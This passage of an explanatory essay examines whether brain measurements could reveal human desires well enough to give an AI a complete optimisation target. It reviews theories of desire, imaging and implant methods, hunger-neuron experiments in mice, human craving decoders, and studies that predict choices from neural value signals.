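# Reading human desires from the brain: what an AI could and could not recover

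## What it would mean to read a desire from a brain

Reading a desire from a brain means using measurements of a person's nervous system to work out what they want, instead of asking them or watching what they choose. The idea interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because an AI that could measure what people want would not need anyone to write those wants down. The claim at issue is that such measurement can find simple desires, such as hunger or wanting money, but cannot supply a *universal optimisation target*, meaning a rule that scores everything an AI could bring about in enough detail for the AI to maximise the score without further guidance. The strong form of the claim is that even a perfect scanner could not supply this rule, because many of the preferences it would need do not exist in the brain in any settled form.

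AI developers currently learn what people want without measuring their brains. People or language models supply preferences, often by ranking and comparing, and developers train a model on the results, according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. This practice rests on the view that an AI aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and disputes.

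Words and choices are unreliable evidence for preferences, though. People hide desires that embarrass them. They also act against their own values, as Quanta Magazine notes, and those values change over a lifetime. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that observed choices give little guidance about emergencies and other rare situations, which may matter a great deal morally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object to economists who infer preferences directly from behaviour, because a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

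Whatever a person values presumably leaves some physical trace in the brain, and measuring it might get around the problem that people conceal what they value and sometimes lack the will to act on it. *Machine wanting* (2013), a paper in the philosophy of biology, describes wants and preferences as "physical things or events, not ideas or propositions". If so, there is something to find, though it may be spread widely through the brain and hard to interpret.

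### The early hope

Around 2010, some people who worried about advanced AI expected that finding out what humans want would be mostly a task for neuroscience. They started from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it roughly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Applying the proposal requires first finding out what humans want, which contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, described as applied neuroscience.

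*How to get that Friendly Singularity*, an essay that had appeared on the forum by January 2010, starts from a machine that maximises expected utility, in which one component specifies the goal and a separate one works out how to reach it. Humans are not machines of that kind, but the essay argues that because they are still decision-making systems, some component in them must specify goals too. If that component were found and idealised, the result could serve as the values of an AI. The essay called finding it "a problem of empirical cognitive neuroscience" and urged human scientists to take it up without waiting for an AI to do it.

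A later post, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, defends the same plan against a rival one in which simulated people would do the thinking. It compares humans with *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Building an AI friendly to worms would begin with working out how a worm decides, and the post considers the human case much harder but not fundamentally different. It also expected machine ethics and the neuroscience of morality to grow and come into contact, so that people would be working on the question together before anyone could hand it to an AI. Developers went on to use rankings and comparisons instead. Steven Byrnes's programme, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes, looks to the process by which brains form values. The plan's weakness, visible from the start, was that nobody had shown that a human brain has a separate component for goals.

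### From a cup of tea to a universal target

The word "want" covers several things, some of which would be much easier for an instrument to detect than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes a character, Nora, who wants tea, and her example can illustrate all of them.

Nora thinks of tea, feels the lack of it and gets up to fill the kettle. Her desire is *occurrent*: it is active in her mind or body at that moment. Nora also wants to try new kinds of tea, and this is true even while she is asleep. That is a *standing* desire, and it explains why an unfamiliar tin on her boyfriend's counter catches her eye. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and treat them as dispositions to produce occurrent ones. On either view, they are hard to read from a brain, because most instruments record activity and a standing desire may produce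 none until something triggers it. Whatever persists while Nora sleeps presumably depends on how her neurons are connected.

Suppose too that Nora would like company with her tea but has never said so, acted on it, or noticed it herself. This is a *latent* desire. It is the most valuable kind that brain reading could find, because neither questions nor observation have revealed it, but for the same reason it is the hardest to confirm.

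A *preference* ranks one outcome above another: tea over coffee, say, and coffee over water. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get from one to the other by means of gambles. Set the utility of tea at 1 and of water at 0. Then look for the probability *p* at which Nora is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. At that point

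u(coffee) = *p* · u(tea) + (1 − *p*) · u(water) = *p*.

If Nora is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7 for her. With *n* outcomes, two set the scale, and each of the other *n* − 2 needs its own indifference point. The method works only if Nora can compare every pair of options, including gambles, and does so consistently.

A universal optimisation target is a utility function that covers every outcome a powerful AI could bring about. The AI could change which land grows tea and what the pickers earn, or give Nora a drug that feels exactly like having had tea. The target has to assign a number to each of these outcomes, and to ones nobody has yet imagined. Even a desire for a single cup of tea leaves details open. In the Stanford entry's example, it is unclear whether Nora wants to possess the tea or drink it, and whether she wants it soon or someday. She might also protest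 if it turned out to be stale, laced with arsenic or brought by a robber. An optimiser has only the target's numbers to go on, so they must reflect all these details, which a friend making the tea would fill in without thinking.

### Where to look

To find a desire in the brain, researchers need some idea of what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) identifies three main kinds of naturalistic account, which centre on action, pleasure and reward-based learning. An older tradition ties desire to the good.

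According to the most widely held theory, wanting tea means being disposed to do whatever one believes will get it. This gives researchers a reason to study the brain circuits that select and prepare actions. But actions also depend on beliefs. If Nora wants tea, she can go to the kitchen or to the telephone, depending on how she believes she can get it, so a recording of her planned movement does not identify the desire behind it. Some desires also involve no action, such as wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

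If a desire for something is instead a tendency to feel pleasure when you seem to have it and displeasure when you seem to lack it, researchers should let Nora believe that tea is coming and record her response. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo held that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, a signalling chemical, by the brain's reward system. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, so measuring dopamine does not necessarily measure pleasure.

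Some philosophers hold that wanting tea means seeing it as good. On this view, the desire is a belief, or a perception about as complex as seeing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev, and researchers would have to decode high-level concepts to read it. Experiments on animals might not help much, because rats plainly want things but do not seem to represent anything as good.

Schroeder himself favours a theory based on learning. On this theory, to want tea is to use representations of tea to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards shape later behaviour. This is the most convenient theory for neuroscience because it ties desire to a physical system, the one that releases dopamine. It also allows a desire to keep the same strength while its effects vary with mood and sleepiness. An odd consequence is that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still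 have desires.

On two further views, researchers would have no particular place in the brain to look for a desire. Interpretationists hold that a desire is a state of the whole organism, which has the desire because attributing it makes sense of the organism's behaviour. Brain data would then be more evidence for the interpretation, with no special authority. The Values Lab lecture slides cover the second view, the theory that brains work by prediction, through a 2020 paper by Yon and colleagues. On this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and so expects itself to press. If desires are predictions, there is no separate desire signal to find. It is unclear how this would work for a desire for world peace, a question raised in the slides.

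The disagreement hardly matters for Nora's four o'clock tea, since action, pleasure and learning all indicate that she wants it. It matters much more for remote or abstract wants, such as wanting people she will never meet to live well, because the usual signs may conflict or be faint. An AI with wide powers would need to identify those wants too.

### The instruments

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay. It measures them in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A voxel can represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI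 but locates the source of the signal less precisely. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track changes in blood near the brain's surface. Its resolution is typically on the order of centimetres, and it cannot reliably measure structures below the cortex, according to *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026). This is a serious limitation for anyone who follows Schroeder, because the dopamine neurons lie deep in the midbrain.

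Electrodes inside the skull avoid the blurring. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compiles the settings below from individual studies. They show what researchers have used, not the limits of each method.

| Method | What it records | Sampling in time | Sampling in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | One brain image every 2 seconds | Voxels 2.6 mm on a side |
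| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | 1,024 samples a second | 128 electrodes on the scalp |
| fNIRS | Haemoglobin, by light | Analysed at 1 sample a second | 13 mm between neighbouring optical probes |
| Implanted microelectrodes | Electrical activity of nearby neurons | 30,000 samples a second | 256 electrodes in one area of cortex |

Faster sampling does not always produce a faster reading. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity, so taking ten images a second would not remove the delay.

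Implants have the opposite weakness, poor coverage. Zanichelli and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons inserted a high-density probe and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so that is roughly one in 860 million. Researchers also can't choose the recording site freely, because most intracranial recordings come from patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) warns that clinical constraints leave some areas unsampled. Zanichelli and colleagues think the trade-off between resolution and coverage is fundamental, and that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. They may be right, but that would limit the claim only for desires that can't be read without such detail, and hunger may well not need it.

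### Decoders and their labels

A recording is a table of numbers, and something has to connect the numbers to a want. That is the job of a *decoder*, a statistical model that predicts a mental state or a choice from recorded brain activity. In the simplest kind, the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements,

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where each x might be the activity in one voxel and ŷ is, say, how much Nora wants the drink in front of her. Researchers record many trials for which they already have the right answer, the *label*. They choose the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels, then test the decoder on trials they had held back. Without labels they have nothing to fit the weights to.

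Labels are easy to get when the experimenter controls the content. Yang and colleagues note that when a volunteer listens to a story, the story supplies both the content and the timing. Speech that people generate in their own heads is harder to label, because a decoder may pick up the experimenter's cue instead of the thought. Desires are harder still, because an experimenter can't present one directly. The experimenter can make a desire likely, for instance by withholding water, or can use the person's own rating or choice as the label.

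This last option brings back the problem that led researchers to turn to the brain. If Nora's ratings are polite but untrue, a decoder trained on them will learn to predict those untrue ratings. A partial solution is to train the decoder on cases where words and deeds are trustworthy, then apply it where they are not. Whether the weights carry over has to be tested. For self-generated speech, Yang and colleagues ask for content that the user chose and the decoder had no access to, and a way to check the output against what the user meant. With a latent desire, the user can't provide that check because they can't say what the right answer was.

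Decoders can also seem more accurate than they are. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) reports a dispute over systems that turn EEG into free text, because some of their apparent success may come from the language model predicting likely sentences, or from memorised data. A desire decoder faces the same risk. Most people want money, and most want food around noon, so a decoder could score well by predicting what people usually want while extracting very little from Nora's brain.

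### How a reading can fail

Sometimes the brain contains information about a desire that the instrument is too coarse to detect. A scan might show that Nora wants what is in the cup, but not whether she wants the warmth, the caffeine or ten minutes away from her desk. Better sensors and more data help with this, up to a point. Some detail may be lost before any sensor could detect it if the brain codes value only relative to a reference point, according to one argument from 2011.

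In other cases there is no existing preference to recover. Suppose someone asks Nora whether she would rather have wild tea plants survive for a million years on an Earth without people, or tea gardens flourish for a thousand years with them. She may have no view until she hears the question, and the view she then forms may depend on the wording. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Or she may keep finding that neither option is better and that they are not equal either, which makes her preferences incomplete. In either case, a perfect scanner would correctly find no ranking in her brain before the question.

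The remaining difficulty would persist even with complete data. Nora walks past the kettle every evening. Perhaps she doesn't want tea, or perhaps she wants it badly but is protecting her sleep. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Gabriel traces to work by Ng and Russell in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann consider people who also make mistakes, so an observer has to split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person is after, and a planner, which turns that into actions and includes the person's biases. They conjecture that no simple procedure finds the right split, and cite the long record of failed attempts as indicative evidence but not proof. Brain data would narrow the options, since activity as Nora passes the kettle might reveal a craving she never acts on, but someone would still have to decide whether the craving or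 the restraint counts as what she wants.

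## Hunger, thirst and craving

Hunger avoids most of these difficulties. It has a known bodily cause, an identifiable group of brain cells responds to it, and researchers can check a reading by offering the animal food and seeing whether it eats. If brain reading works for any desire, it should work for hunger, and it does. However, the first researchers to record these cells during a meal did not see what they expected.

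### How an energy shortage becomes a search for food

Hunger begins outside the brain. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin into the blood, while fat tissue releases another, leptin, in amounts that reflect the body's fat stores. Both act on the arcuate nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain. Some of these cells are AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related protein, one of the chemicals they release. Ghrelin makes them more active and leptin makes them less active. Nerve cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus also excite or inhibit them. When AgRP neurons are active, they release their chemicals into other brain regions and the animal starts to look for food. POMC neurons, which are mixed in among them, have the opposite effect.

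Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded this in live mice. They gave AgRP neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and placed an optical fibre above the cells to collect the light. The light gives a single, continuously updated number for the whole population. After an injection of ghrelin, the signal began to rise within about half a minute, and at five minutes it was 71% above its starting level. An injection without the hormone had no effect.

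### Switching hunger on and off

A signal could rise with hunger without causing it, since stress or the time of day, for instance, could affect both. To find out whether AgRP activity produces hunger, researchers have to change that activity and leave everything else alone.

In 2011, two groups made mice eat by activating their AgRP neurons. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of these neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew when the light reached more neurons, flashed faster or lasted longer. It was specific to eating rather than drinking, and the mice needed no training.

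Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, activated the neurons with a drug instead of light. They gave AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that responds to an otherwise inert drug. They tested the mice in the daytime, when mice normally eat little, and gave them plenty of food beforehand. In the first half hour, the mice ate nearly four times as much on the drug as the same mice did on salt water.

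Well-fed mice on the drug would also work for food. Each pellet required three more nose pokes than the last, and they kept going about as long as mice that had fasted for a day. They ran about and dug for hours if the cage contained no food, but this extra activity disappeared when food was present, so the drug had not simply made them restless. In other mice, Krashes and colleagues used a receptor that quietens the neurons, and those mice ate less at the start of the night, when mice usually eat most.

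Destroying the neurons has had less consistent effects. According to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, this reduced or even ended eating in some experiments on adult mice, but not in all. Other circuits can presumably partly replace the neurons' function.

### A signal that falls before the meal

Chen and colleagues recorded AgRP neurons in ten mice that had fasted overnight and were then offered chow. The neurons' activity dropped within seconds of the chow's arrival, and on average 96% of the drop had happened by the first bite. Before anyone had recorded these neurons during a meal, researchers generally expected their activity to fall gradually as the animal ate and nutrients reached its blood.

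| What the mouse encountered | State of the mouse | Change in AgRP signal | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stopper | Fasted | +5% | 5 minutes |
| Chow | Fasted | −37% | 5 minutes |
| Chow | Fed | −5% | 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% | 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fed | −24% | 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | Fasted | −39% | 2 minutes |
| Smell of peanut butter only | Fasted | −12% | 1 minute |

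The small change in fed mice that saw chow did not differ significantly from their response to the stopper. The effect of smell alone wore off within eight minutes. When the experimenters took the chow away again, activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen. The drop therefore depends on how good the food is and whether the mouse can get it, and it is too fast for digestion to explain. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* found a likely route for the effect in a group of neurons that excite AgRP cells and also go quiet within seconds when food appears.

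*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports electrical recordings from single AgRP neurons, and their firing also fell with feeding. The optical fibre averages over many cells, so its signal alone could not rule out that a minority became more active while the rest fell silent.

*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers an explanation for how AgRP neurons can cause eating even though they go quiet at mealtimes. In the study, researchers used light to stimulate these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, and offered food only after turning the light off. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food, even the first time. The effect of AgRP activity evidently outlasts the activity itself. In a 2015 announcement by his university, UCSF, Zachary Knight,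 who led the recording work, suggested that drugs acting on these cells might alter "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the next bite.

A hunger decoder that treated AgRP activity as a gauge would give a low reading as a famished mouse took its first bite. These neurons do play a part in eating, but their activity doesn't show how much the animal wants to eat at that moment. It took both recording and stimulation to find this out. Recordings alone might have suggested that the neurons have little to do with eating, and stimulation alone might have suggested that their activity tracks the animal's current desire to eat. Researchers studying people can usually only record, so they can't use stimulation to catch such mistakes.

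In similar experiments, mice did not drink after their thirst neurons had stopped firing, and the same was true of salt and the neurons behind salt appetite. The current activity of thirst neurons is therefore a good guide to current thirst, whereas reading hunger also requires knowing what the hunger neurons were doing earlier.

### Craving in the scanner

Researchers cannot routinely put light-sensitive genes into human brains, and fMRI is a poor substitute because a single voxel would average AgRP neurons together with the POMC neurons that oppose them. Most human studies look instead for broader patterns that accompany craving, an intense desire for a particular thing. *Computational approaches to predicting treatment response to obesity using neuroimaging* describes the usual method, which is to show people pictures of rich food and pictures of neutral objects or plainer food, then subtract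 the brain's response to the second set from its response to the first.

The neurobiological craving signature, published in 2023, is a decoder for such responses. Koban and colleagues trained it on people with cocaine, alcohol or smoking addictions who looked at pictures of drugs and food, according to *Craving Prediction From fMRI Drug Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Mahdavi‐Doost, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025). The data came from three scanning studies with 99 participants in total, and the labels were the participants' own craving ratings. The signature distinguished drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy by comparing their responses to drugs with their responses to food.

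That figure describes how well the signature sorts people into two groups, not how well it measures one person's craving at a given moment. A decoder trained on drug craving also worked for food craving, and the reverse. This suggests that the two share a mechanism, but it also means that a high score alone is not enough to tell whether someone craves drugs or food. The researchers could tell because they had chosen the picture each person saw.

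Later tests have had mixed results. *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* found that the signature carried over to a different picture task in people with alcohol use disorder, where scores were related to severity and predicted how patients fared. In *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients*, patients with the same disorder had lower scores on a very low-carbohydrate diet than on a standard diet, but the scores did not correlate with patients' ratings of how much they craved or wanted alcohol. Because those ratings are the only check on the signature, it is hard to tell whether it picked up something other than craving or the ratings were poor.

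Mahdavi‐Doost and colleagues built a separate decoder for methamphetamine craving. They recruited 69 men in treatment for addiction but dropped 18 because of missing data. The men rated their craving from 1 to 4 after each block of pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation, and the typical error was nearly one point. The decoder did somewhat better at separating high craving from low. Given one case of each, it would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

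### Electrodes in the nucleus accumbens

Implanted electrodes give a sharper signal, but from far fewer people. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) reports on two women with binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Each had electrodes implanted in her nucleus accumbens, a small structure in the brain's reward system. In the clinic, the researchers used emotional material to provoke a loss of control, then served a buffet of each woman's favourite foods. In the two seconds before a bite from the buffet, slow electrical oscillations (2 to 8 cycles a second) strengthened by 2.4 decibels in one woman and 5.6 in the other. Before bites of an ordinary meal, the increases were 0.6 and 0.3 decibels.

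When the women felt a craving at home, they swiped a magnet over the implant to save the previous minute of recording. They also rated their craving and hunger in a diary. In the second woman's left accumbens, the oscillations were about twice as strong during cravings as during plain hunger, but her right side showed no reliable difference. Later the implant delivered a burst of stimulation whenever it detected the oscillations, and after six months the women's episodes of uncontrolled eating had fallen by 80% and 87%. As in the mouse experiments, the researchers both read the signal and intervened. But the study had only two patients and no comparison group, and an electrode affects every kind of cell near it.

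Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, used overlapping recordings from the earlier participants and added a third, a woman of 60 who took tirzepatide for diabetes. Tirzepatide mimics two gut hormones and reduces appetite. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* found that compounds acting on the receptors for these hormones quieten AgRP neurons in mice, and that stimulating those neurons partly restores eating. In months two to four after her surgery, while on a raised dose, the woman reported five episodes of severe preoccupation with food. In months five to seven she reported eleven, despite taking the maximum dose. The slow oscillations were clearly stronger during the later episodes than when she was relaxed, but not during the earlier ones.

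The signal was missing from four recordings made in the early months while the woman was reporting an intense craving, so a decoder that relied on it would probably have missed those cravings. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest that the signal reflects a heightened tendency to have such episodes. It also returned before the episodes reached their peak, by about seven weeks in one analysis. These details complicate the simple explanation that the drug suppressed the craving signal for a while and then stopped working. The findings come from ten recordings of craving in one woman, without a control, and recovery from surgery could explain some of them. *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a randomised trial, provides better-controlled evidence that the drug changes the brain's response to food. It found weaker responses to pictures of fatty, sugary food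 in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to represent how rewarding a food is.

In the accumbens studies, what stronger slow oscillations indicated depended partly on how the researchers had sorted the diary entries. Shivacharan and colleagues looked for craving without hunger. Choi and colleagues counted any intense craving, whether or not the woman was hungry, because they thought the line between eating with and without hunger was too sharp. Both groups found stronger slow oscillations, and their data partly overlapped.

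### One signal, several states

Slow oscillations in the accumbens occur during sleep as well as craving, so Shivacharan and colleagues let the implant stimulate only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Even in waking hours, the signal was not always specific to craving.

Inferring a mental state from brain activity that often accompanies it is called reverse inference. Experiments usually establish how often a signal appears when someone has a craving. A person reading desires needs to know how likely a craving is when the signal appears, which is a different quantity:

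P(craving | signal) = P(signal | craving) · P(craving) / P(signal).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person craves food 5% of the time, and that a brain signal is present in 80% of those moments and 20% of all others. The signal will then be present 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23% of the time. Cravings account for only 4 of those 23 percentage points, so when the signal is present, the chance that the person is craving food is only about 17%.

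Context helps show what a brain signal means, since a signal that appears when someone is standing in front of a buffet probably concerns food. Combining many regions also helps, because a pattern across the whole brain can be more specific than activity in any one place. This is part of the appeal of the craving signature. Ambiguity is much less of a problem with AgRP neurons because researchers can identify them by cell type.

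### Wanting without liking

Even a signal specific to craving would not show whether the person will enjoy what they crave. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the motivation that a food or a reminder of it sets off, from *liking*, the pleasure of eating it. The two normally occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems, and one can be strong when the other is weak. An addict, for instance, may want a drug badly but get little pleasure from it.

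People may also crave food more without enjoying it more. *Dorsal Striatum and Its Limbic Connectivity Mediate Abnormal Anticipatory Reward Processing* found that obese and normal-weight people rated foods as about equally pleasant, although their brains seemed to respond differently to pictures of them. The paper suggests craving as the explanation and cites earlier evidence that stress produces much more craving in obese people. This support is weak because the study had only 35 participants and the brain differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distinction still matters for brain reading because a decoder trained on craving measures wanting and could give a high score to something the person will not enjoy.

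### What a reading of hunger leaves out

Bodily drives can be read from the brain for reasons that may not apply to other desires. Their strength varies along a single scale. Hunger and thirst also have dedicated circuits, and a reading of them can be checked against facts outside the brain, such as the hours since the last meal or the amount eaten at the next one. Craving is a harder case because the reading is usually checked against the person's own rating.

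Nora's friends could learn little about what to cook for her from even a perfect hunger reading. The AgRP signal falls further for peanut butter than for chow, so it contains some information about how appealing a food is, but they could not use it to learn whether she would rather have soup or a curry, or whether she wants dinner for the food or for the company. She might also accept cake when the reading is low, because wanting dessert after a meal "doesn't require hunger at all", as Knight says in the UCSF announcement.

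Some people argue that looking only at the brain is too narrow, because the body keeps its blood sugar, acidity and much else within safe limits without the brain representing most of these goals. On this view, an AI that served only the brain's desires might neglect them. It is debatable whether a person *wants* these goals met, but few people would be indifferent if an AI ignored them.

The most serious limitation of the recordings is that they don't show whether the person endorses the urge. Before she joined the trial, the woman on tirzepatide had thought constantly about cupcakes and roast beef sandwiches. She ate when she was not hungry, felt guilty afterwards and wanted to resist. An AI that judged what she wanted by the strength of her craving would have ordered the sandwiches. In the two earlier participants, the implant responded to the same kind of signal by trying to suppress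 the craving. The oscillations could not determine which response was right, but the women had already decided by enrolling in a trial to control their eating.

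## Money, snacks and other goods

To choose between soup and an equally filling curry, Nora presumably has to compare how much she wants each, and she may also have to weigh them against a concert ticket or $20 in cash. Neuroscientists who study such choices look for a *subjective value signal*, meaning brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person wants the thing in view. They have found one in many experiments, but they have rarely checked whether reading it works better than asking the person.

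### From bids to predictions

A value decoder needs labels, but people may answer carelessly when asked what they would pay for something. Many researchers therefore use an auction that gives people a reason to bid honestly. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) gave participants $20 and asked them to bid on foods and household goods. If a bid came up in the final draw, the researchers also drew a random price between $0 and $20. Participants who had bid at least that much bought the item at the random price, and the others kept their money. Because the bid affects whether participants buy the item but not the price, they gain nothing by lying. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to Nora. If she bids $9, she may have to buy it for $8, and if she bids $3, she may miss the chance to buy it for $4.

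Choices between pairs of goods can serve as labels too. The researchers also scan the participants while they look at the goods, and for each pair they subtract the brain's response to B from its response to A. Call the difference in the first voxel d₁, in the second d₂, and so on. A logistic model turns these differences into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

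Suppose, with invented numbers, the decoder uses two voxels with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and b is zero. Soup produces a response 1.0 higher than curry in the first voxel and 0.4 lower in the second. Then z = 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.0, and the probability that Nora picks the soup is about 73%. If both differences were twice as large, the probability would be about 88%. If the two dishes produced identical responses, it would be 50%. Researchers test the fitted decoder by measuring how well it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

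### One scale for unlike goods

This research repeatedly identifies two brain regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes) and the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens). *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 200 datasets in which activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex follows the value people place on food, durable goods, gambles for money, gifts to charity and political options.

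Money is convenient to study because the experimenter can set the amount and the odds exactly. A ticket with a 50% chance of $20 has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 = $10. If Nora dislikes risk, the ticket may be worth only $7 to her, and a brain signal that tracks subjective value should reflect the $7 rather than the $10.

In an experiment that Ifat Levy and colleagues published in 2011, volunteers in a scanner decided whether to play lotteries, which showed where each person's brain responded to the value of money. The researchers then recorded from the same places while the volunteers looked at goods such as DVDs and stationery, and used the recordings to predict which goods they would later choose. If the brain valued money and goods on unrelated scales, these predictions should have been no better than guesses. According to Webb and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, the original method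 predicted 56% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the pairs of goods whose brain responses ranked furthest apart, it predicted 83% correctly.

This is evidence for what neuroscientists call a common currency, a single scale on which the brain compares unlike goods. A common currency would be the closest thing in the brain to a utility function, with one number for each option. The evidence only partly supports this idea. Earlier work that Cross and colleagues cite found a shared value signal, but also separate signals for food and for other consumer goods in neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex.

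The 56% is low partly because of the "startling degree of measurement error" that Webb and colleagues found in the brain data. Noise in the d's pulls the fitted weights towards zero, so the predicted probabilities drift towards 50% even when the underlying signal is strong. The volunteers also reversed 9.3% of their choices when they faced the same pair again. Even when the model used the size of the differences as well as their order, the brain measurements explained choices barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings did. Combining the two worked better than using prices and ratings alone, which suggests that the scans contained extra information. But this test measured how well the model fitted the choices used to build it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

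### A hundred snacks

The volunteers in Levy's experiment made some purchase decisions during the scan, which may have put them in the mood for shopping. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2014, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting choices from scans of people who did not know they would be choosing. Their interest was practical, because surveys about hypothetical purchases tend to overstate what people would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. They also cited studies, some of them on smokers, suggesting that brain measurements might improve on self-reports because some of the processes behind a choice are unconscious.

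Participants went without food for four hours, then looked at pictures of 100 snacks while in the scanner. Each picture appeared three times, for just under three seconds each time. The participants knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end. They didn't learn until after the scan that they would also choose between snacks, in 50 pairs, with a chance of receiving one of their choices. Finally, they rated how much they liked each snack.

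Eight of the 35 participants moved their heads too much for their scans to be usable. For the first ten of the other 27, the same snack could appear in several of the pairs they chose from, and the decoder predicted well over 80% of their choices. The researchers thought this accuracy was too good to be true, and worked out why. Among some 45,000 voxels, one was likely to respond only to pretzels by chance. If a participant usually picked pretzels in the training pairs, the decoder could use that voxel to recognize pretzels and predict the same choice again, without detecting any desire for them. For the remaining 17 participants, each snack therefore appeared in only one pair.

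The researchers built a separate decoder for each of these 17 people. They fitted it on 48 pairs, predicted the two they had left out, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. With so many more voxels than choices, almost any 48 voxels could fit the training data perfectly and still predict nothing. The researchers first kept the 1% of voxels that best separated chosen from rejected snacks in the training pairs. They then looked for the weights that maximised

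(average log-likelihood of the observed choices) − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. About 21 voxels were left on average.

The decoder did significantly better than guessing for nine of the 17 people, compared with about one expected by luck alone. For these nine, it predicted 68.2% of choices correctly, less than the 72.9% implied by its own probabilities. Across choices, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability the decoder gave its favoured snack went with a rise of about 8 points in how often the person chose that snack.

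These figures leave out the other eight people, for whom the decoder was right only 53.5% of the time. Across all 17, the rate was 61.3%. The 68.2% figure probably overstates the decoder's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers selected the nine people by how well it predicted these same choices.

The decoder's confidence was just as high for the eight people it could not read. Its probabilities implied a success rate of 72.6% for them but were unrelated to their actual choices. Smith and colleagues looked for differences that might explain the failure, including how quickly people responded to attention checks, how strongly their ratings varied and how much they moved, but found none. An AI with such a decoder would have had to compare the predictions with Nora's choices to learn whether it was reading her well, because the decoder's confidence would not have shown this.

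It is also unclear what the decoder was detecting. Its accuracy fell when the researchers restricted it to the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Attention and arousal also vary with value, so voxels that reflect them help predict choices. The same ambiguity made craving signals hard to interpret.

### What a prediction is worth

Information theory gives a way to compare these success rates. Learning the outcome of an even choice provides one bit of information. A prediction that is right with probability *p* provides, on average,

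1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

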